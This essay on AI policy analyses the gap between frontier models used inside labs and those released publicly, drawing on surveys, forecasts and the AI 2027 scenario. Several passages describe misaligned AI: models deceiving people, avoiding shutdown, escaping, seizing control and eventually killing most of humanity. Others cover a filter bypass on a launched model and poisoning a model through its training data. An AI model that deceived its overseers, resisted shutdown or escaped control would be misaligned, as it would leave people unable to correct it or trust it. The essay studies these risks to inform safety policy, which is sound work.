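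That news doesn't seem to have raised the public's overall attention to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of a survey of about 1,300 adults, most of whom took part in both. The first round ended on 20 March and the second began on 16 June, after the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch and suspension of Claude Fable 5. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first round and 76% in the second. Opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% over the same months, so the survey could detect a change in opinion. But the question about AI news could miss some increases in attention, because someone who had already heard a lot in February and then read about Mythos Preview in April would have given the same answer twice.

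### What did people think AI could do?

The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closest to testing whether people know what AI can do, rather than whether they have heard of it. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, a polling firm asked 2,000 adults when AI would be able to do various things, if it couldn't already, and scored 16 of their answers as right or wrong. Of those adults, 24% got at least 12 right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer.

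Most people knew that AI could recommend films and translate, but could not run a successful company. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive humans, and even fewer its ability to act to avoid being shut down. The institute that commissioned the survey campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, and what counts as "deceiving" is open to argument. Still, people did worst on behaviour that an ordinary customer would rarely notice. They mostly learn about such behaviour from system cards and news reports, so selling them a newer model might not teach them much about it.

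Two YouGov polls asked how AI compares with people who do a job professionally, and how it will compare in ten years. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,122 adult citizens from 8 to 11 August. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 from 31 March to 2 April, and ended five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The table gives the share who answered "somewhat better" or "much better" than professionals.

| Task | Now (asked August 2025) | In ten years (asked August 2025) | Now (asked April 2026) | In ten years (asked April 2026) |
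|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 57% | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 29% | 44% | 34% | 37% |
| Scientific research | 24% | 34% | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 32% | 22% | 31% |

The answers about the present are hard to mark as right or wrong. In April 2026, 24% thought AI was worse than professionals at creating software, including 12% who chose "much worse", and another 23% weren't sure. Claude Opus 4.6, which was publicly available, could complete about half of METR's test tasks that take skilled people 12 hours, so "much worse" is hard to defend. But "somewhat worse" was a reasonable answer, because a professional also has to work out what a client wants and maintain the result for years.

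By April 2026, respondents expected AI to make almost no progress in software or scientific research over the next ten years, and slightly fewer thought it would beat professional translators in a decade than thought it already did. Part of this is noise, since the 2025 poll had a margin of error of 3.9 points and each person in 2026 answered for a random 15 of 22 tasks. Even so, expectations fell by 7 points for software and 12 for translation while the models were getting better.

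Some of these answers probably express dislike of AI rather than a prediction. In 2026, 46% of respondents expected AI to affect society badly, and someone who resents AI may not want to tell a pollster that it will outdo surgeons. If so, the poll makes people seem less informed than they are, and better information would change fewer of their answers.

Many people also misunderstand how chatbots work. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults in August 2025, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) later reanalysed the results. Of those surveyed, 45% thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. To someone who thinks AI retrieves stored answers, a report that a model had solved an open problem in mathematics would sound like science fiction, because a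 database cannot contain a proof that nobody has found yet.

### Forecasters who follow AI closely

Specialists have also underestimated AI, even though they don't have these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) and members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked them about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five. This is much shorter than the length it completes half the time.

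The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, which was already above the public's forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left in the year. The question asks for the longest horizon reached in 2026, so the final answer can't be lower than that.

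The longer forecasts look even more cautious. The median expert expected a horizon of 8 hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 would mean doubling roughly every three years. Mythos Preview had just doubled the record by itself, though one jump doesn't establish a trend, and the experts may have expected progress to slow.

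In another of the institute's comparisons, experts' median forecast for the best 2026 score on a coding benchmark was 14%, and GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The two figures may refer to different sets of problems, so this comparison is weaker evidence.

Mathematics provides a third comparison. In late 2025, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and Alpöge announced his proof about a year later. If experts had thought the breakthrough equally likely in every year, 60% by 2040 would imply about 6% for the first:

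1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06

The experts could have been right to give this event a 6% chance even though it happened, but their forecasts missed in the same direction in all three comparisons. They had also heard and discounted warnings from the leaders of AI labs. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what those leaders were warning about.

Releasing models earlier could still improve public understanding, even if people who study AI for a living underestimate it from public evidence. Those underestimates are forecasts, and an expert can know exactly what today's models do and still be wrong about next year's. The knowledge gap in AI 2027 is mostly about the present.

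Limited access also partly explains the low forecasts in the METR comparison. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for eight weeks when the survey opened. The forecasters could read its system card, but most of them could not try the model, and METR had not yet published its result. The ability they were forecasting for December already existed in April. If the model had been on public sale and METR's result had been available, many of them would presumably have given a higher forecast.

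Some of the panel did change their views in response to public AI developments. The institute asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. Those who followed AI most closely changed their minds more, although the same releases and announcements were public to all three groups over those nine months.

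### Would using the models change minds?

Using a model might persuade people in a way that reading about it does not. Before releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI already sold similar language models to developers, but few people outside the field paid attention until they could type a question into a web page and get a fluent answer.

Polls fit this story only loosely. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The share rose seven points each year, with no larger jump in the first, though the 2022 figure may already include people who had just tried ChatGPT. The question also measures attention rather than knowledge. In 2026, after Pew dropped an introduction to the question, the share was 48%.

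AI use can also grow without people feeling better informed. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, while the share who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI went from 47% to 45%. People may rate their own knowledge more modestly as they learn more.

The scored test from the Future of Life Institute avoids that problem. Low scorers were more likely than adults overall to have never used AI tools, but high scorers used AI about as often as everyone else. People may therefore learn something about AI from using it at all, but little more from using it often. The survey can't establish even that trying AI teaches people about it, because people who are curious about AI are likely both to try it and to read about it.

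Some evidence suggests that users are impressed. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reported that 49% of Americans who used language models thought the models were smarter than themselves. But this argument requires comparing users with similar people who hadn't used a model. An experiment could give a random half of a survey panel the best available model for a month, then test both halves' knowledge of what AI can do.

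Even with public access, most people would not try the tasks that a new frontier model does better. Someone who asks for recipes and help with emails would have noticed little difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A public release of Agent-2 might likewise have impressed programmers and left most other people's views unchanged.

Release probably improves public understanding mainly through the few people who test a model hard. Once a model is on sale, academics, journalists and rival companies can check the developer's claims without its permission. Everyone else can then rely on their findings instead of trusting a company with something to sell. Without access, people have good reason to doubt spectacular claims, because no outsider can check them. The Riemann proof was an exception because outsiders could check it by running a file of code, but few of the abilities that matter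 in the scenario, such as speeding up AI research, could be checked that way.

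## How much of the scenario's speed depends on the gap?

OpenBrain's research would speed up enormously in 2027 even if anyone could buy its newest model, because the acceleration comes from using AI for research inside the company, which OpenBrain could do with a model it also sold. Withholding its models saves OpenBrain some chips and keeps its rivals slower, but by the scenario's numbers it would probably lose only a few months if it released them. The gap depends on the speed much more than the reverse, because fast research turns an ordinary delay before release into a very large difference in capability.

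### What goes into the takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the period between March 2027 and superintelligence into three steps. OpenBrain starts with a superhuman coder and first needs a superhuman AI researcher, which does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and in large numbers. Next it needs a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better at AI research than any person. Finally, it needs an AI that is vastly better than people at every cognitive task.

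For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help and with a fixed supply of chips. They also estimate the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how much using AI speeds up algorithmic research, at the start and end of the step. A simulation then raises the multiplier gradually from the first value to the second and adds up the calendar time.

A short formula comes close to the simulation's medians. If humans alone would need *H* years, and the multiplier grows exponentially from *A* to *B* as the work gets done, then

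calendar time = *H* × (1/*A* − 1/*B*) / ln(*B*/*A*)

| Step | Humans alone | Multiplier, start to end | Formula | Simulation's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

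Humans alone would need 118 years to do work that takes about ten months with AI help. The formula slightly overestimates how long the first step takes, probably because it leaves out the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

In this calculation, each company's multiplier depends on the latest AI systems it has, whether or not it has released them to the public.

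Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make research 5 times as fast, and none of the gains they count requires keeping the model from anyone else. With cheap, fast programming, a lab could concentrate its chips on whichever project matters most at the moment, which they guess would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Running smaller experiments and wasting less computing power on bugs would each multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2, and running more elaborate experiments would multiply it by 1.1 to 1.5. They subtract a little because copies of one model share the same blind spots, which leaves about 5.8, and they settle on 5.

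### What a four-month delay is worth

A multiplier of *m* makes overall progress about (1 + *m*)/2 times as fast, so multiplying a release lag by this factor converts it into months of progress at the ordinary pace. The multipliers in this table are based on the scenario, but the conversions do not appear in it.

| Average multiplier during the delay | Overall speed | Progress in four months, at the ordinary pace |
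|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (early 2026) | 1.25x | 5 months |
| 3 (Agent-2, January 2027) | 2x | 8 months |
| 7 (Agent-3, March to June 2027) | 4x | 16 months |
| 25 (August 2027) | 13x | 52 months |

The third row roughly matches the case of Agent-3. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 4 in March to 10 in June, and the public gets Agent-3-mini in July. In those four months, OpenBrain makes about 16 months of ordinary progress, slightly more than the time between OpenAI's o1 preview in September 2024 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

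A company that released every model exactly four months after its staff began using it would therefore have a modest capability gap in 2026 and a huge one in 2027. The gap would grow without the company becoming any more secretive, and someone who tracked only its release dates would not see it grow.

The same effect applies to the Chinese developer DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues put it six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and only two months behind in August 2027. At the multiplier of early 2026, six months equal 7.5 months of ordinary progress. Between June and August 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25. If it averages 17, two months equal 18 months of ordinary progress. DeepCent's disadvantage, measured in ordinary progress, therefore more than doubles even though its delay shrinks by two-thirds.

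### What if OpenBrain released every model at once?

If OpenBrain sold each model from the day its staff began using it, the most obvious drawback would be that serving customers would use chips. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario, estimates how a leading AI company divides its computing power. He calls this part of the supplement a best guess and not an informed forecast.

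| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Customers' share of the company's computing power falls, but the total grows so much that they still use far more than before. In 2024 they use the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time, and by late 2027 about 2 million. Dean expects their share to fall partly because the company delays releasing its 2027 models, which it does because they are so useful for its own research. The delay is therefore a result of the research speed-up in his forecast, though it also frees some chips that add to the speed-up.

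More of those chips come from training runs than from customers. Between 2026 and late 2027, the share of OpenBrain's chips used for experiments rises by 29 percentage points, while the share for training runs falls by 20 points and the share for customers falls by 15. OpenBrain would therefore have more chips for experiments even if the customers' share never changed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland provide a rough way to estimate how much a lab slows down when it loses chips. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their normal pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier researchers, whose work needs more chips. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, a lab that keeps a fraction *f* of its chips works at about *f*^0.4 of its former pace.

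If OpenBrain raised the customers' share of its chips from 13% back to the 2024 level of 33% in late 2027, its research would slow by an estimated 10% to 29%. The 29% figure assumes that all 20 points come from experiments, which would keep 43% of their chips. A sensible lab would spread the cut more evenly. If every other use kept 77% of its chips, research would slow by only 10%.

Demand for a model like Agent-3 could far exceed what a third of OpenBrain's chips could serve, but OpenBrain could limit that demand by raising the price.

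Extra revenue would make up for only part of the loss. Even with delayed releases, Dean expects the leading company to earn $140 billion in 2027 and spend $100 billion on computing power. If releasing models sooner brought in another $25 billion for chips, OpenBrain would have a quarter more computing power at the same prices and do research about 9% faster. Much of that gain would come too late to matter in 2027. Dean expects shortages of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, two things AI chips need, to limit production throughout the period. OpenBrain would mostly have to outbid other buyers, so the extra money would slow its rivals more than it would increase chip production.

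#### Faster rivals

Release would make a much bigger difference to OpenBrain's rivals. In July 2027, trailing American companies have systems close to what OpenBrain had in January. If those systems triple the pace of the companies' algorithmic research, as Agent-2 did for OpenBrain, the companies' overall progress is twice as fast as normal, compared with about 5.5 times normal for OpenBrain by June.

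With access to Agent-3, a large rival could nearly keep up. In Dean's illustration of the end of 2027, OpenAI is the leading company and uses 20% of the world's AI computing power, while Google uses 16% for its most advanced AI work and Anthropic uses 11%. By the same rule about chips, a rival with 16% could do research at 91% of the leader's pace. In June, that would mean a multiplier of about 9 and overall progress five times as fast as normal, instead of twice as fast. A rival with 11% would progress a bit over four times as fast as normal.

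These figures are probably too high, because a rival that rented Agent-3 would still lack OpenBrain's unpublished methods. But the rival would not need OpenBrain's weights or many of its chips. OpenBrain uses only 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers, and the rival could run the experiments, which need far more, on its own chips. It could also train a model on Agent-3's answers and keep some of the ability if OpenBrain later cut off its access.

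DeepCent's example is less encouraging about how much access to a strong model can speed up research. DeepCent has stolen Agent-2's weights and trained the model further, but in August its multiplier is 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the slower pace mainly to a shortage of chips, since DeepCent has half as many as OpenBrain. According to the survey-based rule, having half the chips should slow it by only about a quarter. Either DeepCent's older model explains much of the difference, or chips matter more than the survey suggests. If chips matter more, serving customers would also slow OpenBrain by more than 29%.

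*Beware delaying public deployment* says the biggest downside of release is plausibly that it helps other developers, which brings powerful AI sooner and shrinks the leader's lead. The paper still tentatively favours release. Faster rivals would not slow OpenBrain down, and it may even learn from them, but OpenBrain would find it harder to pause if several companies were days rather than months behind.

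#### Earlier intervention

If anyone could use Agent-2 in January 2027, governments might intervene months earlier than they do in the scenario. How much this slowed OpenBrain would depend on the intervention. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which could make algorithmic research 70 times as fast, and replaces it with Safer-1, which could make it only 20 times as fast. By January 2028, Safer-2 roughly matches Agent-4's capabilities in October 2027, so the intervention delays OpenBrain by about three months.

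It also gives OpenBrain more chips. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to effectively shut down the five leading American rivals' projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, which would make its research about 44% faster by the rule used above. The American field as a whole slows down, but within a few months OpenBrain is moving faster than before.

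An order to stop using new models for research would be far more effective, because it would directly lower the multiplier. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and immediately restarts older models to continue the work.

OpenBrain could also close the gap by not using each model internally until it was ready to sell. If testing delayed Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5 by six weeks each, the delays would total 18 weeks, or about four months. The actual loss would be smaller, since OpenBrain would keep working with the previous model in the meantime. A rule requiring this wait could still slow OpenBrain more than selling its models would.

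### Is AI already speeding up research?

All this assumes that using AI inside a lab greatly speeds up its research. The evidence from 2026 supports a moderate speed-up, though most of that evidence comes from the labs themselves.

In August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

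That share doesn't convert directly into a multiplier. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. But this calculation ignores the help Claude can give with work that people lead. Kokotajlo and Lifland reject such calculations because an AI that chose much better experiments could speed up research a lot even if it carried out none of them any faster.

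METR's November investigation of Anthropic is better evidence because it tried to measure speed. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the company's own index of test results. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR gave a broader range of 1.3 to 3. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI.

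This implies a multiplier close to the scenario's. AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made overall progress 1.72 times as fast. Since overall speed is (1 + *m*)/2, the multiplier *m* would be about 2.4. The confidence interval gives a range of 1.8 to 3.9, which doesn't include the uncertainty about the 80%. In January 2027, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 2 with the latest version of Agent-1 and 3 with Agent-2. Anthropic seems to have been in the same range three months earlier.

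The true figure could be lower. METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Diario Popular, Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The figure could also be higher if the comparison were with a lab that used no recent AI, as in the scenario, because AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers before October 2025.

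METR's result is also relevant to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 revision, which lowered the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. If the multiplier at Anthropic was really above 2 by October 2026, the original scenario may have been closer to the truth on this point than the revision suggested.

In informal Slack polls, however, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Waiting for experiments probably explains part of the difference between 12 and 1.9, but the difference is still a reason to be careful with the later steps of the takeoff forecast, which rely on small surveys of researchers. For one estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the answers of five current or former lab employees who imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. The employees guessed that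 overall progress would be between 1.5 and 20 times the current pace.

Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while selling new models within a few months of training them, so at least the early part of the acceleration doesn't require long release lags. But its filters on frontier AI development left rivals with less than its own researchers had. Nobody has yet tried releasing a model that is excellent at AI research without such filters.

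The 2026 evidence is of little use for judging multipliers of 10 or 50, which OpenBrain reaches only after AI has taken over coding completely. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, according to Diario Popular. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but development could accelerate further by default.

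### How much speed would remain?

If OpenBrain's research were 29% slower throughout, every step of the takeoff would take 1.4 times as long. The nine months from March to December 2027 would become almost 13, and superintelligence would arrive around April 2028. With the milder estimate of 10%, it would arrive a month later than in the scenario.

Applying the harsher estimate to the whole period is reasonable. In early 2027, experiments use only 14% of OpenBrain's chips. If OpenBrain restored customers' 2026 share of 28% by taking chips only from experiments, research would slow by the same 29%.

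Kokotajlo and Lifland's own forecast also has a median date of April 2028, because the story runs slightly faster than their model. Even if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their 80% range for superintelligence extends from June 2027 to after 2100. The accuracy of the multipliers therefore matters far more than whether OpenBrain sells its models.

The AI Futures Project has since made its forecasts somewhat slower for reasons unrelated to public release. In August 2026, it estimated that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. It also changed its model to account for the training a lab needs before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Slower research would also shrink the capability gap. If OpenBrain's multiplier averaged 4 instead of 7 while the public waited for Agent-3-mini, those four months would bring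 10 months of ordinary progress instead of 16.

The conclusion that most of the speed would remain depends on research accelerating itself. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, better software immediately helps to produce still better software. They contrast this with GATE, an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, in which investment drives software research and takeoff is slower. If GATE is closer to the truth, a lab that sells its best models widely could attract more money and progress faster, and secrecy would slow OpenBrain down.

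Money clearly matters for the half of progress that comes from computing power. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as the year before, according to Epoch AI. Dean had expected the leading company to spend $40 billion. A lab could hardly keep up that growth if it went years without a better product to sell. But OpenBrain goes well under a year without one, from Agent-1-mini in late 2026 to Agent-3-mini in July 2027, and it probably ordered most of the chips it uses in that time before it started withholding anything.

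## How much of the scenario's politics depends on secrecy?

OpenBrain's research would run almost as fast if it sold its newest models, but the politics of 2027 would change more. Six events make up most of the political story in AI 2027, and only the shock at Agent-3-mini's release clearly requires OpenBrain to withhold models. Others would go differently if OpenBrain withheld its models but published its test results, and two would probably happen with or without secrecy.

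### Six events without the gap

The second and third columns of the table cover hypothetical cases. In the second, OpenBrain sells each model as soon as its staff begin using it, but publishes little about it. In the third, OpenBrain sells nothing new but publishes all its test results, including any signs that a model is working against its makers.

| Event in 2027 | If OpenBrain sold the model | If OpenBrain only published its results |
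|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-2 (February) | Still likely | Still likely |
| Allies stay in the dark (until August) | No | No, though they still couldn't use the model |
| Rivals push for regulation too late (July) | Perhaps no push at all | Probably an earlier push |
| Agent-3-mini shocks the public (July) | A series of smaller shocks | Less surprise, but the same economic jolt |
| A leak sets off a backlash (October) | Still possible | No leak, and probably an earlier backlash |
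| A small committee makes the decision (October) | Still possible | Still possible |

China wants the weights whether or not the public can use the model. In mid-2026, when OpenBrain has been selling Agent-1 for months, Chinese leaders are already debating whether to steal it. Customers only get answers from a model on OpenBrain's servers, but with the weights DeepCent can run as many copies as its chips allow and train the model further. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a theft of Agent-2 that takes under two hours, with about 25 servers each leaking about 4% of a three-terabyte file. Releasing Agent-2 might make the theft less urgent, because China could buy some of the model's help legally or through middlemen, but it might also make the theft easier by putting copies of the weights on more servers.

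Britain is uninformed because OpenBrain neither sells Agent-2 nor tells the British government about it, and doing either would solve most of the problem. In October, the allies are angry partly because they discover that America has been placating them with obsolete models, but European leaders also accuse America of "creating rogue AGI". A government that had bought access to Agent-4 could still make that accusation if OpenBrain had hidden the evidence of misalignment.

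The trailing American companies ask for regulation in July, when they realise they can no longer compete. If they could rent Agent-2, they would be less far behind and have less reason to ask. If OpenBrain had published Agent-2's results in February, the other companies might have asked five months earlier, though they may well have heard something anyway, since OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share homes with people from other AI companies. Their push fails because OpenBrain already has the President's support, much of it won in private briefings. Congress could have questioned OpenBrain's account sooner if it had seen Agent-2's results.

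Agent-3-mini is a shock because OpenBrain has sold nothing better than Agent-1 and its cheaper variant for more than half a year. The new model is better than the typical OpenBrain employee, and companies almost stop hiring new programmers after its release. If OpenBrain had sold Agent-2 in January, employers would have made some of these changes earlier and the public would have had more time to adjust. AI would probably still have been unpopular, since 10,000 people had already protested against it in Washington in late 2026, before OpenBrain withheld anything.

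The October leak could still happen if OpenBrain had already released Agent-4. The most damaging part of the memo is the evidence that Agent-4 may be working against OpenBrain, and a company could hide that evidence while selling the model. The backlash also draws on older grievances about jobs. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment has risen by 1% in a year.

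The committee's vote is the hardest event to reconcile with the view that knowledge changes decisions, because the public knows the same facts in both endings. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the slowdown vote to immense public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment. If the same ten people vote in both endings, two of them changing their minds is enough to decide whether humanity survives. The leak still matters, because the White House sets up the committee in response to it. Without the leak, OpenBrain's leaders might have decided alone.

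A month later in the race ending, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans support negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he shouldn't stop while America is winning, and he agrees.

In the slowdown ending, the most important information comes from outside experts, and OpenBrain gets it without selling Agent-4 to the public. The company brings in several dozen alignment researchers, making its alignment team about five times as large. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 until the copies contradict each other, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut the model down.

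Of course, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote both endings, so the effects of publicity in the story are their judgement and not evidence.

### The argument for a small gap

According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, one reason nobody acts effectively in AI 2027 is that only the leading company and a few senior officials can see the intelligence explosion, while public releases are months behind. The post applies this to real policy, arguing that a lab should not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use.

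The argument starts with a simple model of AI takeover. A company uses an AI internally to build a more capable one, then releases the new AI. If the new AI can take over and has that goal, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it internally to build the next one, and the cycle repeats.

The catastrophe in AI 2027 happens after a release, but safety checks are needed earlier because the goals of the released AI depend on the AI that did the research to build it. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 in the autumn of 2027, and Agent-5's successor kills almost everyone in 2030, so a check in 2030 would come more than two years too late.

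People could still try to keep such an AI from the public, but the post gives four reasons why this would probably fail. The AI might convincingly appear safe or outmanoeuvre the people who opposed its release. It would be so useful that competition would push its developer to sell it. It might also escape, or someone might steal and release it.

The non-profit METR had already made part of this case in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It explains that testing a product before release makes sense if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption, but that a powerful AI model can also harm the public while it is still inside the lab, for example if someone steals it or an employee misuses it.

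The danger of internal use isn't by itself a reason to release models early. If the main risk comes from OpenBrain using Agent-4 for research, the direct solution is to restrict that research, as one commenter on *Beware delaying public deployment* concluded. Release helps mostly indirectly, by giving more people an accurate picture of AI so that they can demand restrictions. It would also help directly, by letting more people share in the power that AI brings and letting safety researchers study better models and use them in their work.

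### Training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo (2025) made a related argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published the same month as AI 2027. He defines AGI as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He predicts that its makers would try to keep it secret for months while using it to build something better, because they would fear public backlash, faster competition and being shut down.

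Under secrecy, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the President early, so the President would see a later whistleblower as a traitor rather than a public servant. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AI that this small group believes is aligned. Even if the AI did what they wanted, they would have unprecedented power and would be tempted to use it, perhaps just to avoid going on trial for risks they had taken earlier.

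Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would start a race that the least careful company would win. He now believes that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would find out about secret progress even if Americans didn't. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He had also hoped that a well-meaning company would get to AGI first, but now thinks that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse such power.

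His remedy is more limited than public release. Once a model passed certain test scores, its developer would publish how well its best internal models performed. It would keep the weights secret but give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish its reasons for thinking the model was safe, and let employees criticise those reasons in public without approval.

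Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. The upper figure fits the scenario, where OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers in its silo. The labs of 2026 fell far short of that increase. Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-like access, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Several hundred people with good access might still achieve a lot, since a few dozen are enough in the slowdown ending.

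Labs announced new capabilities sooner than Kokotajlo expected. He guessed that they usually did so 3 to 9 months after a capability first existed. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 42 days after putting it into internal use, and disclosed Model 2 between 14 and 44 days after training ended. His estimate may still be right for models that outsiders don't know about.

### Would release do more harm than good?

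*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that releasing a model could help terrorists and criminals. It concludes that delaying the release of the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably make people safer in the short term. Over one to five years, the effect is less clear, because a series of small releases shows people the risks and lets more defenders prepare. In the longer term, the worst threats may come from technologies that superintelligent AI invents. Specific defences against today's threats would then matter less than how well society had adapted to AI in general.

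According to the post, biological attacks are harder to defend against than hacking, but a model can refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering many defenders. Refusing hacking questions hinders defenders more, because security staff need much of the same help as attackers.

The post tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system, and a wave of attacks on hospitals and banks would do great harm while falling far short of a global catastrophe. Safeguards would not fully solve the problem. The government suspended Fable 5 three days after its launch, reportedly because someone had found a way around its filters.

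A lab could also keep the gap wide on purpose, so that defenders always had better models than attackers. The post objects that this would be expensive and take great discipline. If a much better model then reached the public suddenly, as Agent-3-mini does, society would also be less prepared than after a series of small improvements. Anthropic found a compromise in 2026. Its partners had 63 days with Mythos Preview before Fable 5 came out, and Fable 5 still sends hacking requests to an older model. Defenders kept their advantage in hacking while the public got most of the model's other abilities, so giving defenders time is a better reason to withhold some abilities than to withhold a whole model.

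Speeding up rivals is a more serious problem with release, because it would shrink the lead that a cautious company could use to slow down. In the scenario, the main argument against pausing Agent-4 is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

Kokotajlo thinks rivals are already racing as hard as they can. That answers this objection for published results but not for products, because a rival that can rent Agent-2 gets much of its threefold research speed-up, rather than just learning that such a speed-up is possible. Labs could block customers from using a model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has tried to do, but then outsiders couldn't test the ability they most need to understand.

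Finally, delaying release could be a first step towards slowing development. *Beware delaying public deployment* considers this very possible, and asks people who favour delay for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily while it was withheld from the public. The order on Fable 5 also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it may have interrupted internal use, but according to the post it did not delay development. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within days of pausing much of the internal work on its most capable models, but safety concerns could explain both decisions without one having caused the other.

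### Security without secrecy

*The Hidden AI Frontier* treats theft and sabotage as the main dangers of hidden models. Thieves who want the best model have to take it before release, and saboteurs can do the most damage while developers are still changing it. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's answers by adding as few as 100 corrupted examples to its training data. A sabotaged model used to train its successors could pass the flaw on to them.

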